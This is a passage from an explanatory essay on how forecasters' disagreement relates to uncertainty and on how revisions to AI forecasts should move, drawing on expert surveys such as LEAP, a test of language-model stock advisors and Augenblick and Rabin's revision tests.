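Suppose three forecasters predict what percentage of US work hours AI will assist in 2030. Their central forecasts are 10%, 18% and 26%, and each forecaster's probability distribution has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. An analyst can pool the three distributions by picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's distribution.

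Let μᵢ be the central forecast of forecaster i, σᵢ² the variance of that forecaster's distribution, and m the average of the central forecasts, which is 18 here. An outcome Y drawn from forecaster i's distribution misses m by

(Y − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − m).

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because Y − μᵢ averages to zero. The first square averages σᵢ² and the second is a fixed number. Averaging over the forecasters then gives

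total variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − m)².

The first term is the average individual variance and the second is disagreement. This decomposition holds for any panel, regardless of how accurate its forecasts are. For the three forecasters, the average individual variance is 36 and the disagreement is (64 + 0 + 64)/3 = 42.7. Disagreement therefore makes up 54% of the total variance of 78.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.9.

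If the three forecasters met and agreed on 18 without learning anything new, the pooled standard deviation would fall from 8.9 to 6, but AI use in 2030 would be no easier to predict.

### Small disagreement, large error

The same algebra works with the actual outcome y in place of the draw:

average squared error = (m − y)² + disagreement.

Suppose a panel's central forecasts are that AI will assist 17%, 18% and 19% of work hours, and the actual share turns out to be 40%. The average squared error is 22² + 0.7 = 484.7. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the squared error of the panel's average forecast. Disagreement among the forecasters measures only the second term, the variance of their forecasts.

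Disagreement among forecasters sets a minimum for their average squared error. With central forecasts of 10, 18 and 26, that average will be at least 42.7 whatever happens, and it will be that low only if the outcome is 18. The three forecasters' own distributions imply an average squared error of 36, so the actual average is certain to be larger than they expected.

On a single question, good forecasters' disagreement can exceed their individual variance. Over many questions, though, calibrated forecasters' squared errors match their stated variances on average, so their disagreement can't exceed their individual variance. Disagreement therefore can't make up more than half of a calibrated panel's total variance in the long run. A panel that stays above half can be identified as overconfident before the outcomes are known.

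### Common shocks

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng published a model in 2010 that describes when disagreement is a fair substitute for uncertainty. They split each forecaster's error into two parts,

y − forecastᵢ = λ + εᵢ,

where λ is a common shock that hits everyone and εᵢ is a private error, independent of λ and of the other forecasters' private errors. On any one question, all the forecasters face the same outcome and the same λ, so their forecasts differ only through εᵢ. Disagreement therefore measures the variance of the private errors. Each forecaster's total error also includes the common shock, and the variances add:

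uncertainty = disagreement + variance of common shocks.

Uncertainty here means the variance of one forecaster's error, which is the same as individual uncertainty if the forecaster is calibrated.

Suppose private errors have a variance of 1 at every horizon, and each year adds common shocks with a variance of 0.5. One year ahead, uncertainty is 1.5 and disagreement accounts for 67% of it. Ten years ahead, uncertainty is 6 and disagreement accounts for only 17%. If the economy becomes turbulent and the variance of a year's common shocks rises to 3, uncertainty one year ahead rises from 1.5 to 4, while disagreement stays at 1. Disagreement is therefore most useful for the near future in calm periods, and most questions about AI don't fit those conditions.

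The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a shock that surprised all three groups surveyed. Experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, forecast the length of task, in hours of human work, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model was at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. By 8 May a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

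### Professional forecasters

Economists can check how well disagreement among forecasters measures uncertainty, because some surveys collect data on both. Participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters have given a central forecast and probabilities for ranges of possible outcomes since 1968. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999.

Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros pointed out in 1987 that forecasters can agree on a central figure while all being very unsure of it. In the American survey data they used, disagreement was usually smaller than individual uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng found support for their own model in the same survey. For the euro area, Abel, Rich, Song and Tracy found only a very weak relationship between disagreement and uncertainty in forecasts of growth and inflation. Glas concluded in 2020 that the strength of the relationship depends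 on the forecast setting and on how economists measure the two quantities. These findings fit the modest correlations that Kozeniauskas and colleagues found in American data.

Some forecasters are also consistently more uncertain than others, as Rich and Tracy (2018) found for euro-area forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*. A survey's average individual uncertainty can therefore change just because different people answered it.

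When forecasters report whole distributions, analysts don't need to infer uncertainty from disagreement. In *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, Binder, McElroy and Sheng use the European survey to measure uncertainty as the variance of each forecaster's distribution, at horizons of one to five years. Many published AI forecasts consist of a single date or number, so disagreement between forecasters is the only spread an analyst can calculate.

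### A council of AI advisors

Share prices allow a stricter test of disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, because outcomes are known within months and past volatility can also be used to predict forecast error. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) analysed forecasts that language models had made for iPulse AI, an investment research platform. Ramdowar founded the firm that develops the platform and so has a commercial interest in it, though the results do little to promote it.

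The forecasts came from ten configurations of Google's Gemini models, each assigned a style of reasoning, such as searching for accounting problems or following cycles of debt. They predicted how far the prices of 232 assets, mostly shares, would move over about three months. Ramdowar averaged the forecasts from configurations that shared a style, leaving seven per asset, and used the standard deviation of those seven to measure disagreement. Four rounds of forecasts, issued between April and July 2026, gave 928 outcomes. Within each round, Ramdowar sorted the outcomes into four equal groups by disagreement. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points and the volatility estimated for the forecast period from prices over the previous 60 trading days.

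| Disagreement among the seven | Error of the council's average forecast | Error of forecasting no change | Volatility from past prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

The council's errors were smaller when the advisors agreed, but this is not a reason for investors to trust them more in those cases, because the errors of the no-change forecast, which ignores the advisors, fell just as steeply. The error of a no-change forecast is the size of the price movement, so the advisors disagreed most about the assets whose prices went on to move furthest. Their disagreement forecast volatility but did not indicate when their judgement was useful. Over the whole panel, they did no better than the no-change forecast, with an average error of 15.15 points against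 14.99.

Past prices contained most of the information in forecasters' disagreement. In each round, the rank correlation between disagreement and past volatility was between 0.56 and 0.69. The quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement had an average error of 10.31 points, compared with 7.97 for the quarter with the lowest past volatility. In a regression that included both measures, volatility was clearly related to the size of the error, but disagreement had no detectable relationship with it.

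However, the advantage of past volatility depends on the first of the four rounds. Without it, the gap between the two selection rules shrinks from 2.34 points to 0.02. The rounds also overlap in time, so they cover little more than one stretch of market history, and a few hundred assets can't make up for that if they all respond to the same news. The seven styles ran on the same family of models, so their shared errors would not appear as disagreement.

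Agreement about direction was no better as an indicator of reliability. When at least six of the seven styles predicted the same direction, the sign of their average forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. When Ramdowar scored the majority's direction instead of the sign of the average, the 44% rose to 54%. The apparent benefit of agreement came from cases in which a few large forecasts gave the average the opposite sign from the majority.

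For a stock, the price record makes the advisors' disagreement more or less redundant. Nobody has a record like that for the proportion of drug sales in 2040 that will come from drugs discovered with AI. Disagreement may be the best available guide to the spread of possible outcomes on such a question, but there is no record to check it against.

### What AI experts disagree about

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel set up to collect forecasts of this kind every month. Its first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. For quantities, participants give a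 central forecast and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fit a distribution to each person's three numbers, pool the distributions and split the variance as in the three-forecaster example.

Across all the questions that allow it, individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance in the experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%. The split varies from question to question:

| Question | Year | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
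|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2040 | 48% | 52% |

Disagreement accounts for an average of 51% of total variance, just over the 50% limit for a calibrated panel. In Lahiri and Sheng's terms, this leaves no room for common shocks, and it is hard to believe that AI will produce none. For drug sales in 2030, disagreement accounts for 59% of total variance, which makes it 59/41 = 1.44 times the average individual variance. Whatever the true figure turns out to be, the experts' average squared error will be at least 1.44 times what their own distributions imply.

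Some of this split may come from the method. Three percentiles give little information about the tails of a distribution, so the fitted variance depends partly on the shape the researchers assumed. If the experts had fatter tails in mind, their individual uncertainty was larger than estimated.

Disagreement also depends on who answers. Of the LEAP experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the main results barely changed.

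On yes/no questions, even strong disagreement among forecasters can add little to the total variance. LEAP experts gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Their lower quartile was 30%, their median 60% and their upper quartile 81%. The average for three forecasters with those probabilities is 57%, so the total variance is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245. The average of their individual variances is 0.201, which leaves 0.044, or 18% of the total, for disagreement. The share is small because even the forecasters at 30% and 81% are each quite uncertain about the outcome.

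### Pace of progress or economic effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, and agree on the economics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and the final sample included 69 economists and 52 people who worked in AI companies or AI policy.

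The researchers described three scenarios for AI in 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. Under moderate progress, it can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

Participants also gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of outcomes such as GDP growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each set of percentiles. They had not asked for full ranges under slow or moderate progress, so they merged the two into one scenario and calculated its mean and variance from the other forecasts. For example, an economist who expects growth of 2.5% overall and 4% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, must expect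 (2.5 − 0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 2.1% under the merged scenario. For some answers the calculated variance was negative, which means that the person's forecasts contradicted each other or that the fitted distributions were wrong. The researchers excluded these answers, which made up about a fifth of the economists' forecasts on some questions.

The next step is to apply the panel identity twice, once across scenarios and once across forecasters, which splits the variance into four parts. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters of GDP growth:

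| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. Together they give rapid progress a 25% chance. A's forecast counts for more in the rapid scenario because A thinks it likelier, so the panel's expected growth is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6% under rapid progress. A similar calculation gives 2.24% otherwise, a gap of 5.36 points. The four parts are then:

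| Part of the variance | Calculation for A and B | Share for A and B | Share for the economists, growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19 | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74 | 78% | 4.9% |
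| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.0225 × 5.36² = 0.65 | 11% | 0.3% |

In the second row, 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances of the two central forecasts within each scenario. In the third, 0.165 is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each person's probability of rapid progress. In the fourth, 0.0225 is the variance of the two probabilities.

A and B disagree mainly about the pace of AI progress, as Cunningham would expect. The real economists don't. Their disagreement about growth within a scenario is some fifty times as large as their disagreement about which scenario will happen, and the pattern is similar for other outcomes:

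| Outcome | Disagreement about effects, 2030 | Disagreement about effects, 2050 | Disagreement about pace, 2030 | Disagreement about pace, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16.1% | 19.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation | 11.6% | 39.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment | 15.3% | 25.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10% | 13.8% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The economists' disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for little of the variance because they expect growth to differ little between scenarios. Its contribution is the variance of their probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap in growth between scenarios. The published shares imply that the probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points and that the gap in 2030 growth is only about one percentage point. The contribution is therefore 0.08² × 1², or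 about 0.006, out of a total variance of 2.2.

The LEAP panel's answers to a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 provide some independent support for this. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median forecast of growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both.

Because the method merges slow and moderate progress, it counts the effects of disagreement about their relative probability as disagreement about economics. The economists' probabilities of slow progress varied widely, with an interquartile range of 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for 2030 were similar, at 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. The misclassified disagreement therefore accounts for only about 2% of the total variance, out of the 16% attributed to economic effects.

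Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine different levels of AI, one just past the threshold and the other far beyond it. Their different growth forecasts would then count as a disagreement about economics when they came from different assumptions about AI, a problem that is harder to quantify. Participants' written explanations suggest that most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

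The result also applies only to the people who answered. Cunningham's claim is about a debate that includes people who expect AI to make the economy grow by 20% or 30% a year, and the sample has hardly any of them. The median AI expert in the survey expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s under rapid progress, compared with 3.5% for the median economist. The larger the effect someone expects from rapid AI, the more their forecast depends on whether rapid AI arrives, so Cunningham may be right about the wider debate even if economists disagree mostly about the economics.

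### Further ahead, and under rapid progress

Disagreement accounts for more of the uncertainty in the economists' forecasts as the horizon lengthens, whereas in Lahiri and Sheng's model it should account for less, because common shocks accumulate. The standard deviation across the economists' central forecasts of labour force participation, the share of adults who have or are looking for a job, rises from 1.4 percentage points for 2030 to 4.3 for 2050. The standard deviation of a typical economist's own forecast rises only from 3.7 to 5.2.

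One explanation is that economists forecasting in ordinary times can all rely on the same long-run average. An economy with highly capable AI has no such average, so each forecaster relies on a different theory, and the theories' predictions diverge with time. Another explanation is that people make their ranges for distant years too narrow. The AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050 point to this second explanation, since disagreement makes up 62% of their variance, well over the limit for a calibrated panel. Both explanations could be true.

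In the survey, the spread of economists' forecasts depends on the pace of AI progress. For growth in 2030, their pooled standard deviation is 1.36 percentage points under slow or moderate progress and 1.98 under rapid progress, nearly 50% larger. Under rapid progress, their pooled 80% range for labour force participation in 2050 runs from about 45% to 65%, compared with 62% today. A planner could use this much as an investor uses a forecast of a volatile month, but would first have to predict the pace of AI progress.

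Better predictions of that pace would narrow the economists' range for growth only slightly. Differences between scenarios account for 5% of the variance in their forecasts for 2030, so knowing for certain which scenario was coming would still leave about 95% of it on average. For the invented forecasters A and B, who expect rapid AI to add several percentage points to growth, the same knowledge would remove 89% of the variance.

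## How far forecasts will move and what others will forecast

Economists who forecast 2030 growth will revise their figures as evidence about AI arrives. If their beliefs are coherent, they can't expect to revise up or down on average, but they can say how large the revisions are likely to be. Some surveys also ask people to forecast what other forecasters will say, usually because the event itself is too distant or too vague to score.

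### Why revisions average out to zero

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance today but expects to give it 30%, on average, next month. The forecaster should already say 30%. A coherent forecaster's probability today must therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

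Only the average revision has to be zero, so one direction can be much more likely than the other. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that the probability will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

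### The probability fixes the total movement

Let p be the probability today and q the probability after the next piece of news. The movement is (q − p)². The uncertainty is the variance of the yes/no outcome, which is p(1 − p) before the news and q(1 − q) after it. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows p today, and q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds at every step, so it also holds for the total. Augenblick and Rabin base their tests on this identity. Once a question resolves, no uncertainty is left, so the expected movement from today until then is p(1 − p).

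For a probability of 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, however the news arrives:

| How the news arrives | Possible paths | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| One announcement settles the question | 20% chance of a jump to 100% (movement 0.64), 80% chance of a fall to 0% (0.04) | 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16 |
| An interim report, then the answer | The report moves the probability to 40% or 0% with equal chances (0.04), and a probability of 40% then has 0.24 still to come | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.16 |
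| The event has the same small chance of happening in each of ten years | 80% chance that it never happens and the probability drifts down to zero (0.004), 20% chance that it does (0.78 on average) | 0.003 + 0.157 = 0.16 |

Forecasters don't need to predict separately how much a probability will move in total. The timing is still worth forecasting, because the movement in any period should equal, on average, the uncertainty they expect to be resolved in that period. If evidence on a 20% question arrives evenly over four years, the expected movement is 0.04 a year, which corresponds to a typical yearly change of √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If the only evidence is a test result in the final month, the probability should stay at 20% until then.

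Actual movement can be very different from expected movement. In the ten-year example, four out of five forecasters would see almost no movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record with little movement is therefore never good evidence of incoherence, though one with a lot of movement can be. By one of their bounds, a coherent forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.2. Exceeding that would take seven swings between 20% and 80%.

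### Volunteers, an algorithm and a betting market

With many records, the ratio of average movement to the average fall in uncertainty should be close to 1. Augenblick and Rabin calculated it for three sets of probabilities:

| Source of the probabilities | Size of the record | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
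| An algorithm on the baseball website FanGraphs, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The volunteers moved their forecasts 20% more than what they learned justified. Random errors in the reported probabilities would also create movement, but to explain the excess they would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for probabilities near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made more than the average number of forecasts, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

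The FanGraphs algorithm's forecasts moved too little. The algorithm estimated a team's chance of winning from similar situations over the previous ten years, and those averages may have been out of date or ignored details of the earlier play. The Betfair prices were close to coherent, and when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, the ratio fell to 1.01.

A ratio above 1 means that probabilities tend to drift back towards 50% after moving away from it. Overreacting to news and giving too little weight to earlier beliefs can both cause this, and the ratio can't distinguish between them. Underreacting to news or clinging to an earlier view gives a ratio below 1. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment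 and in betting and financial markets. Much AI news is weak evidence, such as one benchmark score or an executive's remark. If the pattern carries over, AI forecasts will move too much in ordinary months and too little after a real breakthrough.

### Forecasts that drift one way

Many people have become steadily more worried about AI, or have repeatedly moved up the date when they expect it to match humans. The movement ratio is a poor test of this kind of drift. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who processed evidence perfectly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 records, the movement test detected the error 6% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. A simple test of whether the average revision was zero detected it 52% of the time.

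Carlsmith attributes the drift to people not taking distant possibilities seriously until they see them. Suppose someone in 2023 gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their coherent probability in 2023 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%, but they might say 10% because the model doesn't feel real yet.

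Carlsmith made a milder version of this mistake. In an earlier report, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant AI systems being built by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe (5/65) once such systems exist. Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened when facing such systems than an 8% risk would warrant, and concluded that 5% was too low.

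Coherence also means that the chance of a small probability ever growing to x times its current size is at most 1/x. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance must therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. If they would raise it to 10% after seeing a very capable model, and think such a model is more likely than not, 1% is too low.

Some upward drift is coherent, though. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat that has an 80% chance of heading for a waterfall. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. Their chance of dying is 8% now, and it will rise to 10% if no sign appears or fall to zero if one does. The expected movement at the sign is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.08² = 0.0016, while the expected movement over the whole trip is 0.08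 × 0.92 = 0.074. Only 2% of it comes at the sign, and the rest at the waterfall. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may grow a little more worried for years. The boat example would not explain a jump from 8% to 50% at the sign.

Recent revisions to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, have gone in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named individuals, because an average can change just because different people start forecasting. These individuals moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of those who revised in 2025 moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its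 dates had become slightly earlier and its forecasters were somewhat more confident.

Ten people revising their forecasts in the same direction over the same four months is weak evidence that they could have predicted the change, because they all read the same news. Their revisions are closer to one observation than to ten, and three years of such revisions are too few to show that the average revision differs from zero.

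### When the forecast is a date or a level

The p(1 − p) identity applies only to probabilities, but most AI timelines are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster's expected value can follow any path if nothing limits the possible outcomes. On average, an expected value's total squared movement should equal the variance of the forecaster's initial distribution, so judging whether a forecast has moved too much requires knowing that variance.

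The Metaculus forecast shortened from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, moving the expected date some 40 years earlier. If an individual's forecast initially had a standard deviation of 20 years, the chance of its mean moving that far would be at most 20²/40² = 25%. With a standard deviation of 10 years, it would be at most about 6%. Metaculus forecasts come from a changing crowd, so these limits don't apply directly to them.

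The LEAP panel gives a better view of how individuals revise, because it can put the same question to the same people again. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 compares with the rise of humans. The average expected level changed as follows:

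| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual revisions were much larger than these averages suggest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one, so the average squared revision across all 264 was at least 0.26.

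The panel's forecasts moved a lot for nine months. The experts' average distribution in 2026 had a variance of about 1.3, which should overstate a typical expert's own variance because it includes disagreement. If evidence arrived evenly until 2040, nine months would account for about 5% of that, or 0.06. The panel's squared revision was at least four times as large. Evidence may have arrived unusually fast, or the panel may have overreacted. Part of the movement is probably noise, since people seldom give identical answers to a long question nine months apart. If each answer had a random error of 0.3 levels, that alone would add 0.18 to the squared revision. Researchers could investigate by comparing the widths of each person's two distributions, because real learning should make people more certain on average.

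### A volatility index for AI forecasts

The VIX gives investors a single number for expected movement in share prices, and someone could publish a similar index for AI forecasts. It could either measure how much forecasts have moved or predict how much they will move.

For yes/no questions, a predictive index would add little to published probabilities, because a question's probability already determines its expected movement, which is 0.16 for a question at 20%. If evidence arrives evenly, the typical yearly change in that probability is 40 percentage points with one year until resolution and 13 points with ten. The index would therefore rise as deadlines approached, or as probabilities moved towards 50%, even if nothing about AI had become more volatile. It would need a fixed horizon, as the VIX has, and a stable set of questions.

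The index would add information only if it predicted when forecasts will move. Option prices do this for shares, because traders who misjudge next month's volatility lose money. An AI equivalent would be a contract that pays according to how far a forecast moves in the coming month. The forecast itself would have to be heavily traded, because otherwise someone holding the contract could profit by moving it. Without such a contract, the index would rest on somebody's assumption about when evidence will arrive.

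An index of past movement would be easier to build but also easier to get wrong. Augenblick and Rabin show that random errors with variance σ² add about 2σ² to the movement at every reading. If the errors in a published probability have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, daily readings over a year add 365 × 2 × 0.02² = 0.29. That is more than the 0.16 of movement expected over the lifetime of a question that starts at 20%. Monthly readings would add only 0.01. If forecasters leave old answers in place, however, the index would show calm even in a month when nobody had looked at the question.

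A version that avoids most of these problems would follow the same people on the same questions, compare how much their forecasts move each month with how much their uncertainty falls, and publish the ratio. The ratio would show whether forecasters were overreacting, but not how much AI's effects will vary.

### Scoring people on each other's answers

A forecaster who predicts the effects of AI in 2100, or the effects of a policy that nobody adopted, will never receive a score. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and paying each person for predicting the other group's median answer. The reasoning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

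Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on more than one answer. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all write 0, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well. This is why the method relies on people with strong track records.

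In the formal model behind the method, each forecaster does best by reporting an honest estimate, but the model assumes that forecasters start with no information in common. Shared information changes this result. Suppose a well-known report gives an estimate of 100, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence pointing to 140. The honest estimate is 120. The forecaster also expects the others' private evidence to average 120, so their honest reports should average (100 + 120)/2 = 110. A forecaster rewarded only for matching them reports 110. If everyone reasons this way, the expected average falls to 105, then 102.5, and eventually to 100, where the reports no longer reflect any private evidence. A forecaster who also cares about the truth reports a number between 100 and 120.

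Karger and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They also warn that forecasters may adjust for biases they expect in others, make little effort, or collude with a friend on the other team.

In their first experiment, in June 2021, 1,284 online participants answered ten questions about events at the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, a second that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. The table gives each group's median score, in standard deviations relative to the random-prize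 group's average. Lower scores are better.

| Basis for the prize | Central forecasts | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did as well on central forecasts as people who predicted the outcome, but slightly worse on the full set of percentiles (p = 0.03). The second result is weak evidence of how well they judged spread, because the researchers scored each percentile by its squared distance from the outcome. That score isn't proper, since a forecaster who gives the same value for all five percentiles beats one who gives the same central forecast with an honest range.

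The experiment also tested the method on an easier task than the one it is meant for. Participants were trying to match superforecasters, who had a reason to be accurate because the outcomes they were predicting would be known within weeks. On a question about 2100, both groups would be predicting each other's forecasts.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommended the method for forecasts of human extinction and similar disasters, where feedback is slow. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used it, asking experts and superforecasters for their own probabilities and for predictions of other participants' answers. Keeping both answers matters because they can differ. In a second study by Karger and colleagues, two teams estimated how 13 policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. In a later survey, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something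 other than their true belief. They put the average difference at about 15%.

### What share will call progress "rapid"?

LEAP's first survey asked for only one of the two. Like the economists' survey, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%.

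Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism from readers, they changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose it. The blogger titotal explains the difference between the two statements in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 85% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected share is then 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 35%. Working backwards from an answer of 23% is harder, because the belief behind it depends on how the expert thinks the panel will vote:

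| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

Even the best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer for the expert in the example is the average, 35%. Under absolute error it would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability. It is therefore unclear what the 23% measures.

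The expected share also contains less information about spread than a probability would. If 23% were the probability of an event, its variance would be 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18, which would also be the expected movement by 2030. But an expert could give an expected share of 23% because they are certain that exactly 23% of the panel will say "rapid", which makes the variance zero, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will, which makes it 0.18.

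The survey's organisers chose the wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a vote can be counted and used to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute also argued that the wording separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert expects the panel to say. Karger added that several pieces of evidence support the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report.

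In its 2026 survey, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. This is the probability that the panel will reach that verdict, which can differ from the probability that AGI will exist. By titotal's arithmetic, someone who gives an event a 23% chance and expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the event happens, should give a 28% chance that the panel will say it happened.

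### Is opinion easier to predict than events?

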